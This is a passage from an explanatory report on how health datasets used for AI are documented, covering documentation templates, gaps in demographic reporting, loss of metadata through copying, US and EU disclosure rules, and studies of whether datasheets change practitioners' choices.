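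Curators who want to use a template also have to choose among five that overlap only partly. Heinke and colleagues broke the templates' questions down into 138 different pieces of information, such as who funded the dataset, and found that 76 of them appear in only one template. The STANDING Together recommendations cover 51 pieces of information, counted by the same method, which involves some judgement. The Healthsheet includes 29 of these, the most of any template, and the Data Card includes 16, the fewest. Thirteen appear in none of the five templates, including the creators' competing interests and any bias that the labelling process may have introduced, which is the fault that made the healthcare cost algorithm unfair.

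Between July and September 2024, 29 people who produce health datasets, use them or do both answered a survey for the same study. Each reviewed a randomly assigned documentation template and could review others. Users rated how helpful the templates would be for developing AI responsibly, and 37 of their 45 ratings (82%) were "useful" or "very useful". Producers rated how easy the templates would be to complete, and ten of their 24 ratings were neutral and six were "difficult". Some participants wanted more detail on demographics than the datasheet or the Nutrition Label requires.

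These answers are encouraging but weak evidence. Participants rated blank templates, so they were predicting how useful a completed one would be. The team recruited them through research meetings, social media and its own contacts, and 62% had already prepared or used some form of dataset documentation. If completed documents are as rare as the search suggests, such experience is probably not typical of people who work with health data.

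### What datasets and papers report about patients

A dataset without a completed template may still describe its patients on a website or in an article, so several reviews have counted how often particular facts are reported in any form. The STANDING Together project published a systematic review of COVID-19 datasets as well as its recommendations, according to the University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI*. The Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* gives a figure for public chest X-ray datasets. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* covers the training data behind published clinical models. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, examined studies that tested radiology software already on the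 market.

The table shows the percentage of datasets or studies that reported each characteristic.

| Source | What it examined | Number | Age | Sex or gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | COVID-19 datasets | 192 | 43% | Under 25% | Under 25% |
| RSNA | Public chest X-ray datasets | 23 | – | – | 17% |
| *Gender and racial bias unveiled* | Papers on clinical models | 390 | – | 69% | 16% |
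| Walston and colleagues | Tests of commercial radiology software | 545 | 14% | 81% | 8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Walston and colleagues counted age only if a study divided its patients into at least two age bands, so a study that gave just an average age didn't qualify. Their figure for sex leaves out 92 single-sex studies, such as those on prostate scans.

Race and ethnicity are the least reported characteristics, partly because practice differs between countries. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* found that 56% of the American studies it reviewed gave the racial or ethnic make-up of their training data, and its figures imply that only about 7% of the others did. But these differences don't explain why 31% of all the studies, and 23% of the American ones, gave no information on gender.

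The COVID-19 review, published in November 2024, also found that only 48% of the datasets gave patients' country of origin. Many lacked information on how the data had been labelled or whether patients had consented. Some included old chest X-rays of children without documenting this. This omission is serious because if most of the uninfected lungs in a dataset belong to children and the infected ones to adults, a model can score well by learning to recognise children.

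Walston and colleagues also checked whether studies reported subgroup performance. Of the 545 studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 also gave the software's results for the same groups. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. The 77 studies covered 52 of the 252 products, and the other 200 had no such study. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), the September press release about the review, gives the impression that all 545 studies reported demographic data, but 153 did not.

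More recent studies were slightly more likely to describe their patients, but the review found no clear increase in the reporting of results by group. Studies funded by manufacturers were neither better nor worse in this respect. The review covers test data, so it cannot show whose data manufacturers used to train their products.

Without separate results, a reader can work out only how bad a group's result might be. Walston and colleagues use the formula

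lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) ÷ x

where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients, or more exactly of the patients with the disease. One widely tested chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients in its studies. If all the missed cases were women, sensitivity for women would be 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.47, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, the formula gives a negative number, so the software could miss every case in that group and still reach 84% overall. This is an extreme case, not a likely one, but the published figures can't rule it out.

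Language is another characteristic that papers often omit. Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, reviewed 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 on models that detect conditions such as depression from what people write. Of these papers, 153 used English text, but 75 of those did not state the language, so readers had to infer it from the models or data. Only four of the 29 papers on Chinese text omitted the language. When the language is not stated, a clinic might assume that the results also apply to patients who write in Spanish or Arabic.

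Poor documentation is common outside medicine too. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four general repositories. Very few pages had more than half the information on the study's checklist. Previous uses of the data appeared on 95% of the pages, collection dates on 19% and unsuitable uses on 2%. Of the 38 datasets about people, roughly 5% had any information on consent. The study first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, so some of these pages may have improved since.

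### Why curators don't document their data

The most obvious reason is the work involved. Heinke and colleagues, several of whom work on the American diabetes study AI-READI, report that its Healthsheet took more than 15 people and over two months to finish. AI-READI is a large, federally funded project with many kinds of data. A small hospital that wants to share a few thousand scans is unlikely to have 15 people to spare, so documentation may be hardest for the places whose patients are already scarce in public data.

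Curators also gain little from documenting their datasets. Heinke and colleagues know of no career or funding rewards for it, and they think researchers prioritize fast publication. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes documentation as less prestigious and less well rewarded than other machine-learning work. These explanations are plausible, but they rest mostly on the researchers' own experience.

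There is better evidence that a repository's design affects what curators write. Rondina and colleagues found summary statistics on every Kaggle and OpenML page they examined and on no Hugging Face page, because only Kaggle and OpenML build them into their pages. PhysioNet's editors check each submission and can send it back if information is missing. Of the platforms that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues discuss, only PhysioNet consistently collects detailed documentation. Most other guidance on documenting health data is voluntary. NeurIPS requires Croissant files, which include fields on responsible AI, but only from researchers who submit there.

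Privacy accounts for some omissions, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that many medical image datasets lack patients' age and sex because someone removed everything a model doesn't need for training.

Some curators may also fear that an honest card will expose faults in their work, although the STANDING Together recommendations treat disclosure as a strength. How often this fear stops people from writing a card is unknown. Heinke and colleagues don't include it among their reasons and didn't ask about it in their survey.

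### How copying removes documentation

Documentation can also disappear after a curator writes it. A hospital might release chest X-rays with diagnoses, a table of patient identifiers, ages and sexes, and a licence. A user who needs only the images and diagnoses to train a model uploads just those to Kaggle or Hugging Face, where anyone can share a dataset. Other people then download this smaller version, perhaps crop the images, and upload it again. After a few rounds, a developer may be unable to tell which hospital the patients attended.

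Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues traced copies of the skin images from the ISIC competitions. In May 2024, Kaggle had 640 datasets explicitly related to ISIC and Hugging Face had 27. The Kaggle versions took up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times the 38 gigabytes of the originals on ISIC's website. Some versions add useful information, such as outlines of the lesions. But several that people had downloaded about 13,000 times gave no original source or no licence.

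The problem extends beyond skin images. Kaggle had 350 datasets related to BraTS, the brain tumour competition. A dataset called "ACDC lung" contained heart images, probably because two unrelated medical datasets share the abbreviation ACDC. Hugging Face had a copy of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation.

Copies of a dataset may lose patient identifiers as well as ages and sexes. Many patients have several images, and without identifiers a developer may put one image of a patient in the training data and another in the test data. The model can then do well partly by recognising the patient, which inflates its measured accuracy. Six of the ten most cited medical datasets provided identifiers at their original source. A user often has to download the whole dataset to find out whether a copy still has them.

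Corrections can also get lost. The website for LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans, used red text to point out errors and updated labels, but copies made before a correction would not show it. Kaggle's quality score is little help, since a dataset can score 100% with an entry on its origins as vague as "uses internet sources". Even careful conversions lose information. MedMNIST, a popular set of medical images in a standard format, has a permanent identifier and tracks its versions, but it lacks patients' age, sex and race.

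Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose that platforms appoint administrators to check licences, identifiers and documentation when a medical dataset arrives, and stewards to look after it later. They recognise that this would cost money and shouldn't depend on unpaid work by the people who create datasets. *In the Picture* (2025) instead introduces a public database that links medical imaging datasets to later research about them. A developer could use it to learn about a known shortcut if their copy still names the original dataset. Until platforms check uploads, downloading from the original source is safest.

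### Drafting documentation with software

Language models can reduce the work by drafting documentation from a paper that describes the dataset. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) tried this on 12 papers with GPT-3.5 and Flan-UL2, both now long out of date. *CroissantMiner* (October 2026) ran a much larger test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 602 papers about datasets from many disciplines and filled in 30 Croissant fields for each. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers compared the drafts with the papers, and at least three volunteers rated each field.

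The volunteers judged the draft fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings. At that rate, a curator would have to correct about five of the 30 fields, which should still be quicker than filling in all 30. The true error rate could be somewhat higher, because people who see a plausible draft first may accept a mistake they wouldn't have made themselves.

The researchers then compared 24 systems. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the whole paper and filled in every field at once. Systems that split the job into several steps did worse. They fell furthest behind on fields that need long answers, such as how people collected and labelled the data, where a model must combine details from different parts of a paper. All the systems were unreliable on these fields, which are also the most likely to explain why a patient group is missing. The volunteers agreed least about fields of this kind, so some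 apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't extract information that the paper doesn't contain. In the 102 papers, 36% of the fields on responsible AI had no answer in the text, compared with 12% of basic fields such as the dataset's name. Fewer than a quarter of the 602 papers gave the dates of data collection or described data missing from the collection process. The model should leave such fields blank, because only the people who collected the data can fill them in.

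Many hospitals also can't upload patient data to an outside service. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs on the hospital's own computers and uses fixed rules instead of a language model. The program reads the files and writes a Croissant description of their structure, including column names, data types and row counts. Its output matched existing descriptions and technical standards on 97% to 100% of the items compared. It processed a version of MIMIC-IV, the Boston intensive care dataset, in 32 seconds.

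Those percentages measure how often the program correctly recognises data types such as dates and whole numbers. Such a description would show that a table has a column for sex, but not how many of the patients are women or why some have no entry. Al Attrach and colleagues estimate that writing a Croissant description by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per dataset, so automating it would save very little of the two months AI-READI's team spent on its Healthsheet.

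## What regulators require about training data and what device makers disclose

Few curators document health datasets voluntarily, so American and European authorities have written rules and guidance on what developers should disclose. Most of these duties don't apply yet. As of 5 December 2026, only one of the four main measures applies, and it ends on 28 December.

| Measure | Who provides the information | Who receives it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
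|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 "source attributes" (US) | Makers of certified health-record software | Hospitals and clinics that use the software | Applies until 28 December 2026 |
| FDA guidance on AI devices (US) | Device makers | The FDA and, in part, the public | Draft, not binding |
| AI Act, Article 10 (EU) | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Authorities and, in part, hospitals | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
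| European Health Data Space (EU) | Hospitals and other holders of health data | Anyone who searches the catalogue | Law, but these duties apply only from March 2029 |

### American health-record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Software companies take part voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to join some Medicare programmes. Many hospitals get predictive tools with this software, such as sepsis alerts or readmission risk scores.

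Certified software has had to show the source of some clinical advice since 2012 (ONC, 2025). HTI-1, a rule issued in December 2023, extended this idea to predictive tools. The new duties began on 1 January 2025 under the timetable in ONC (2023). Users had to be able to see 31 source attributes for each tool, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the rule. These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it, and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

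Several attributes concern representation in the training data. Developers had to describe which patients the data included or excluded, how representative those patients were, and how relevant the data were to the setting where hospitals would use the tool. But ONC set no minimum number of patients from any group, so a description could be complete and still leave a hospital unable to work out how many older women the developer had tested the tool on. The duty also covered only tools supplied by the record company. For a tool that a hospital built itself or bought elsewhere, the record software only had to provide a place to enter the same information.

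On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the requirement began, ONC proposed to end it in a rule known as HTI-5. In its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC said it would "fully remove" what it called the AI model card requirements. The proposal would also have removed other certification criteria, for a total of 34 of the programme's 60, and revised seven. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final version removed only 14. ONC kept its plan to drop the model cards and the risk-management duties.

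The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for three instructions that follow on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). After that, a health-record company may keep showing the cards but will no longer need them for certification. A hospital that wants to compare a tool's later performance with the developer's original description would be wise to save a copy of its card now.

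ONC's proposal would also have dropped the requirement that the software support fields for sexual orientation, gender identity and pronouns, and limited the codes for sex to female and male. ONC had already announced that it would not act against software without those fields. The contents list of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), has no section on patient demographics, so ONC apparently did not adopt this part of the proposal with the rest. If ONC adopts it later, some hospitals may lose the fields they would need to count transgender patients.

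A separate federal rule against discrimination still requires hospitals that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule does not require the companies that make these tools to answer hospitals' questions.

### The FDA's draft guidance

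A company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell AI software as a medical device in the United States. Almost all companies use a route called 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA examines a confidential file, and the public gets a short summary. FDA regulations require the summary to describe the people in any clinical tests that the application relies on, but don't specify which of their characteristics it must cover.

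FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, would make these files and summaries more informative. It recommends that companies describe how they collected their data, how well the data represent the device's intended patients, and how performance varies between subgroups. It also includes an example model card and an example public 510(k) summary that contains one. The second example matters more to hospitals, because buyers cannot see a card that stays in the confidential file.

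None of this is compulsory. The document is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only be a recommendation. But companies often follow final guidance because departing from it can mean more questions from reviewers. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which covers documents it intends to publish if it has the resources after finishing its A-list.

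### The European AI Act

American disclosure rules mostly concern what a company says about its data, while Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also sets a standard for the data themselves. Developers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also check for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and for data gaps that would prevent compliance.

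This comes close to a legal ban on serious representation gaps. A developer could hardly defend the hypothetical hospital dataset described earlier, in which a group makes up 3% of patients but 12% of the target population. But the Act gives no figure for "sufficiently", and even a dataset in which each group's share matches its share of the population can include too few sick patients from one group to test a model on that group. Technical standards are supposed to make such requirements more precise.

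Developers have to set out their compliance in a technical file for authorities and the organisations that assess products. For the training data, the Act refers to "datasheets" and calls for details of the data's origin, main characteristics, selection and labelling. Hospitals get instructions for use instead of the file, and these must include information about the data and about performance in particular groups only "when appropriate". How much a hospital learns will depend heavily on how authorities interpret that condition.

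The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the package was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*). The new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 10 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

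Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's list of stand-alone uses, so the earlier date can apply. Most software that reads scans is a medical device, so the later date applies. A product already on sale by its date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so hospitals could still be using models well into the 2030s that never had to meet Article 10. Until Article 10 applies to a product, European device law requires evidence that it works for its intended purpose, but not a specific account of who was in the training data.

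One amendment may help developers sooner. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, which developers need to compare a model's results between ethnic groups. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the package extends the legal basis for certain processing of personal data to detect bias. This removes one obstacle for developers who already have the information, but it doesn't help much in countries where hospitals have never asked patients about their ethnicity.

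### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is a 2025 law that will let approved researchers and companies reuse health data from hospitals, registries and other holders. Each holder must describe its datasets for a public catalogue and check the descriptions at least once a year. The main duties apply from 26 March 2029, and later for some kinds of data, such as genetic data.

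The law also creates a data quality and utility label, which is compulsory for datasets collected with public funding and optional for others. The label covers technical matters such as completeness, as well as which population the data come from and, where applicable, how representative the sample is. Access bodies, the national authorities that decide on applications to use the data, must investigate a label they suspect is wrong and can revoke it, an outside check that few dataset cards have.

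The label could make up for the lack of patient numbers in the catalogue format's compulsory fields if its entries are detailed enough. A table of patients by age and diagnosis would let a developer check for children with heart failure before applying for the data, but an entry that says "national coverage" would be almost useless for this.

### What authorised devices disclose

The FDA had authorised almost 700 AI devices by mid-2023. The table combines two counts of the information in their public documents. One covered 692 devices and recorded which facts about patients were available. The other covered 691 and also recorded whether companies had reported results for separate groups.

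| Information in the public document | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Count of 692 devices** | | |
| Any demographic information about test patients | 153 | 22.1% |
| Age | 134 | 19.4% |
| Race or ethnicity | 25 | 3.6% |
| Income or other socio-economic information | 6 | 0.9% |
| **Count of 691 devices** | | |
| Number of sites that supplied patients | 127 | 18.4% |
| Results by sex | 49 | 7.1% |
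| Results by age | 37 | 5.4% |
| Results by race or ethnicity | 17 | 2.5% |
| Results by skin tone | 1 | 0.1% |

Skin tone is irrelevant to most of these devices, since more than three-quarters were for radiology, but age is relevant to nearly all of them. Sixty-nine devices had permission for use in children, four of them exclusively, but most public documents did not give the patients' ages. A children's hospital could not tell from such a document how many children a device described as "suitable for adults and children" had been tested on.

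The tests were also often small. Among devices with a published sample size, the median was 300 people. A group that made up 12% of such a sample would contribute 36 people, too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity even if half of them had the disease. Many companies therefore could not have reported precise results for small groups. A rule requiring them to publish the results they have would often reveal that nobody had tested the device properly on those groups, which buyers would still benefit from knowing.

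Scientific papers on commercial radiology software don't fill the gap, since Walston and colleagues found that they rarely report race or ethnicity either.

Both counts stop in 2023, and the FDA's list had grown to 950 devices by August 2024. The counts are therefore a good guide to the older products in hospitals, but they can't show whether the 2025 draft guidance has changed what companies publish.

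### Why published rates differ

Published figures for the share of AI devices that report demographic information range from below 4% to about a quarter, in large part because their definitions of "demographic" differ.

In the count of 691 devices, 95.5% did not report demographic characteristics, which leaves 31 that did. The count of 692 covered practically the same devices but included 153 with demographic information, almost five times as many. The difference seems to come from what was counted as demographic information. All 31 devices gave enough information to calculate the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities, so the first count was in effect a count of devices that reported race or ethnicity. The second count had a similar number of these, 25, but its 153 also include devices whose documents gave only something like an average age.

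The figure of "fewer than 30%" in a 2026 article is compatible with all of these results. It is closest to the 22.1% with any demographic information and would be a very misleading way to describe the 3.6% with race or ethnicity. Without a definition, a reader can't use it to judge whether reporting has improved.

Disclosure rates also depend on whether researchers look for facts about the patients or for any information on the data. Of 24 authorised AI devices for dementia, half had no public information on their training or validation data. This count used a looser standard than the one that found 95.5% without demographic characteristics, so the lower figure doesn't show that makers disclosed more about patients. A device would count as transparent if its maker gave only the number of scans.

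A hospital can use a description of the training patients to guess where a model might fail, and a description of the test patients to see whether anyone checked for those failures. A company may develop a model on scans from one country and test it on American patients for the FDA. If its public summary describes only the test patients, as many do, the training data could have a large representation gap that nobody outside the company knows about.

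All these rates also describe public documents. FDA reviewers see a much longer file, which may include patients' ages and ethnicities even when the public summary omits both. The rates are therefore strong evidence that buyers lack information, but little can be inferred from them about what the regulator knew. They also don't show how many devices work badly for some groups, because a company can write a poor summary of careful testing.

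### The argument over compulsory disclosure

ONC makes the fullest case against mandatory model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety should be left to the FDA and the rule against discrimination. The law firm Reed Smith adds that ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In the final rule, ONC also argues that deregulation would help new companies enter the market, giving hospitals more choice. Tom Keane, ONC's head, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

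Software makers share the general concern about burden, but their public reaction is less specific. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make electronic health record software, welcomed several changes in HTI-5 while still evaluating the rule. Its statement did not mention model cards, so it isn't evidence that the whole industry wanted them removed.

The argument about cost is hard to assess. Pennic reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year continuing indefinitely. That total covers every change in the rule, including the removal of 14 criteria, most of them unrelated to AI, so it can't show that the cards cost more than they were worth.

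ONC's point about the FDA does not apply to many of the predictive tools in health records. These tools fall outside FDA review because American law excludes some software that supports a clinician's decision from its definition of a medical device. Nonalgorithmic notes that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal protection that applies to them. That rule leaves it to the hospital to find out what the company knows about its tool.

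Most public commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the cards were mainly for the teams that buy software, approve it and monitor its safety, rather than for clinicians. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody opened them at the bedside, since a committee choosing between two sepsis alerts has a use for the age distribution of a training set that a nurse on a night shift does not. It doesn't establish whether such committees actually use the information, but "no demonstrated utility" is a demanding test for a requirement that was less than a year old when ONC proposed to remove it.

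Nonalgorithmic also cites WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance and earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These figures became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The example strongly supports checking how AI performs in use, but it is weaker support for model cards, since a description of training data would not have contained either percentage.

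Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) urges health system leaders to do so and provides sample clauses and a pre-purchase checklist. Large hospital groups may get most of what they ask for. A rural hospital with one IT manager has much less bargaining power and may not know what to ask, which is presumably why Runquist suggests a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Those hospitals may also treat more of the patients who are underrepresented in training data. A legal duty to disclose is also more efficient, because a company with 500 customers can write one card instead of answering 500 questionnaires.

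Developers' other main objection is that details of their data are trade secrets. This is reasonable for some details, since a competitor could learn a lot from the names of the hospitals that supplied the scans or from an unusual labelling method. The AI Act addresses this by giving the full file to authorities, who must keep it confidential, but a buyer then has to trust the authority's judgement of what counts as representative.

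The objection is much weaker for a table showing how many patients of each age, sex and ethnicity had the disease, with the model's results for each group. Such a table reveals little about how to build a competing product. A company that has already tested its model properly could produce one at little cost, and it would be harder to fill with vague language than most of the 31 source attributes. Neither the American rules nor Article 10 requires companies to publish one.

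## Whether dataset cards change what practitioners choose

A dataset card can change a decision only if its reader notices a gap and works out whether it matters for the planned model. In a survey by Heinke and colleagues, practitioners rated blank card templates as useful, but few studies have observed how people use completed cards. There is even less evidence on whether noticing a problem this way ends up helping patients.

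### Noticing a problem

The most direct evidence is a small randomised experiment in a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine-learning data, mostly through a meetup group, online forums and referrals. Eight were students, and the average experience was three and a half years. All read a request from a fictional jewellery chain for software that would find faces in its security footage and later recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour.

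Participants also got a folder of 171 photographs of faces, described as a random sample of a larger dataset. Boyd had deliberately made it unrepresentative. About 89% of the pictures appeared to show white people and 71% appeared to show men. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. According to the datasheet, the data reflected a website whose users were heavily white and male, and the people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to this use.

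Participants spent about 25 minutes exploring the material and planning their next steps, thinking aloud while Boyd recorded their screens. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about the plan and its limits and later asking directly about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each participant first raised such an issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
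|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The difference between 64% with a datasheet (seven of 11 people) and 33% without one (four of 12) is large, but the groups are too small to rule out chance. If datasheets had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 22% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.22). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with a datasheet to 69 points better. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, a study would need about 40 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

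Some evidence suggests the datasheet had an effect. Ten of the 11 people who received it opened it without encouragement, and four of the seven who raised an issue unprompted did so while reading it. The one participant who never named an issue was also the one who never opened the datasheet.

The result is weaker for representation gaps than for ethical issues in general. Many participants worried about privacy or about what would happen to a customer wrongly identified as a thief. In Boyd's breakdown by issue, five of the 11 people with a datasheet raised biased training data while working, compared with four of the 12 without one. (These counts may be off by one or two, because the breakdown adds up to 17 mentions of this issue over the whole session, while the paper's text gives 15.) The two groups therefore hardly differed on the issue most relevant to clinical developers, even though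 the datasheet explicitly stated the imbalance.

One explanation is that anyone could see the imbalance by scrolling through the photographs, though one participant without a datasheet looked at them and thought the data almost uniformly distributed. Most clinical data are harder to judge by eye. Nobody can tell from a table of blood results that it contains no patients from rural clinics, so a card might make more difference there than it did with faces. The gap between the groups may also have been narrower because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news. Few developers have had a comparable reminder to check whether their data represent children or primary-care patients.

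Boyd labelled the recordings alone and could see who had a datasheet, so Boyd's expectations may have influenced the labels in borderline cases. For example, one participant described face recognition as scary, and Boyd counted that as recognising an issue. Because of such cases, Boyd did not trust the data enough to compare how long participants took to notice a problem.

Once Boyd asked about ethical issues, 22 of the 23 participants could name at least one. Most of them evidently had the knowledge already but hadn't considered it part of the task. Boyd suggests that simply asking engineers about potential problems might help a lot, and this would take much less work than two months on a Healthsheet. It would probably work less well for gaps people can't guess, such as an exclusion rule applied years earlier at another hospital.

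Members of the public are less likely to notice problems in training data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three online experiments in which 769 people saw sample images described as training data for software that reads facial expressions. In some versions, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones Black, while in others one race was missing. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants did not notice any bias until they saw the software make more mistakes on Black faces. Black participants were more likely than white ones to spot a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

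These participants were not practitioners, and they saw pictures with no written description of the data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that access to the data makes a card unnecessary, since people can look at an unbalanced dataset and miss the imbalance.

### Understanding what the gap means

After noticing an issue, Boyd's participants spent from half a minute to more than nine minutes thinking it through aloud. Those with a datasheet did most of this thinking with it open on their screens. One engineer had dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant to the task, but began to feel uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analysed the effect on the people photographed. Another read how the creators had selected the images and wondered whether software had picked them, in which case faces that are hard for software to detect would be missing. A clinical developer could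 ask the same question about a dataset filtered by an automated quality check.

The datasheet prompted readers to think about ethics six times, and three of those times came from technical passages that didn't mention ethics. This is encouraging for short cards, because a plain sentence about how a hospital chose its scans may be enough to prompt the same thinking.

People who understood the problem disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one suggested matching the population of criminals. Two people with datasheets thought the aim should be similar accuracy for every group, however many photographs that took. Clinical developers face a similar choice between population shares, equal shares and a minimum level of performance, and they can't make it from a count of patients alone.

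Some of the proposed remedies were poor. Two participants considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people. One, who had a datasheet, dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ as well as skin colour, while the other, who had none, looked for software to do it. Participants with datasheets also disagreed about which errors were worse. One feared that a false alarm could bring armed police to confront an innocent customer, while another was willing to accept more false alarms so that fewer thieves escaped.

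People who write cards may learn less from the exercise than its designers hoped. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. Participants saw documentation as useful for finding datasets and introducing colleagues to them. But they concentrated on whether they had permission to use the data and gave little thought to whether they should use it or what could go wrong. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI, although that is a large part of why the questions exist.

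Heger and colleagues warn against reading their interview study as a test of datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions in a Word document, without the guidance on when to answer each one, and had no comparison group. The interviews still cast doubt on Gebru and colleagues' argument that answering by hand makes dataset creators reflect on their choices. A hospital data manager could accurately write "patients under 18: none" without considering that a children's hospital might use the dataset. Heger and colleagues recommend more explicit prompts, with guidance on how particular characteristics of a dataset can cause harm.

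In interviews for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, most clinicians and experts wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the model's training data. Some wanted to know where the data came from so that they could judge whether the patients resembled their own, especially if nobody had tested the model locally. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study of a European clinical network, reports that clinicians lack relevant information from manufacturers and that model cards are not yet widely used.

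Interview requests are a poor guide to what people will open during a busy clinic. American regulators justified dropping their own model cards partly by saying that clinicians rarely looked at them. Doctors may still want the comparison with the training population but not have time to make it.

### Trust in the finished model

Several experiments have tested how descriptions of training data affect people who use a model or are subject to its decisions. These people can't choose the training data, but their trust matters because a hospital may show similar descriptions to its doctors or patients.

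*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) turned the datasheet into a simpler document for the public, with charts of the demographics and short answers about collection and known problems. In the main study, 27 participants, from machine-learning experts to people with no technical background, each looked at four imaginary systems. The documents for the bail recommendation and facial expression recognition systems showed obvious problems, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics. The data for the other two systems, which assessed university applications and recognised voices, were fairly balanced.

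Median trust was 31 with balanced data and 26.5 with red flags, on a scale from 6 to 42. Fairness ratings fell from 22.5 to 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. Chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large. Two-thirds of the participants called the demographic information the most influential part of the document, and 12 said it gave them a clear picture of possible biases. Charts that stated the proportions seem to have worked better than the unlabelled faces used in the later experiments, although the studies differed in too many other ways for a firm comparison.

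Participants may have distrusted the bail system simply because it helps decide who goes to jail. The bail system always had the flawed data and the admissions system always had the balanced data, so the design cannot rule this out. The study also had no group that saw the systems without any document. Five of the 27 participants said that having an explanation raised their trust, whatever it contained, so a card that revealed a serious gap might still have increased their trust overall.

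In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a mock AI system for reading facial expressions, with results the researchers had prepared in advance. Participants first saw a sample of the training data in which either all the labels were correct or half were wrong. Some then saw the system classify four faces. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

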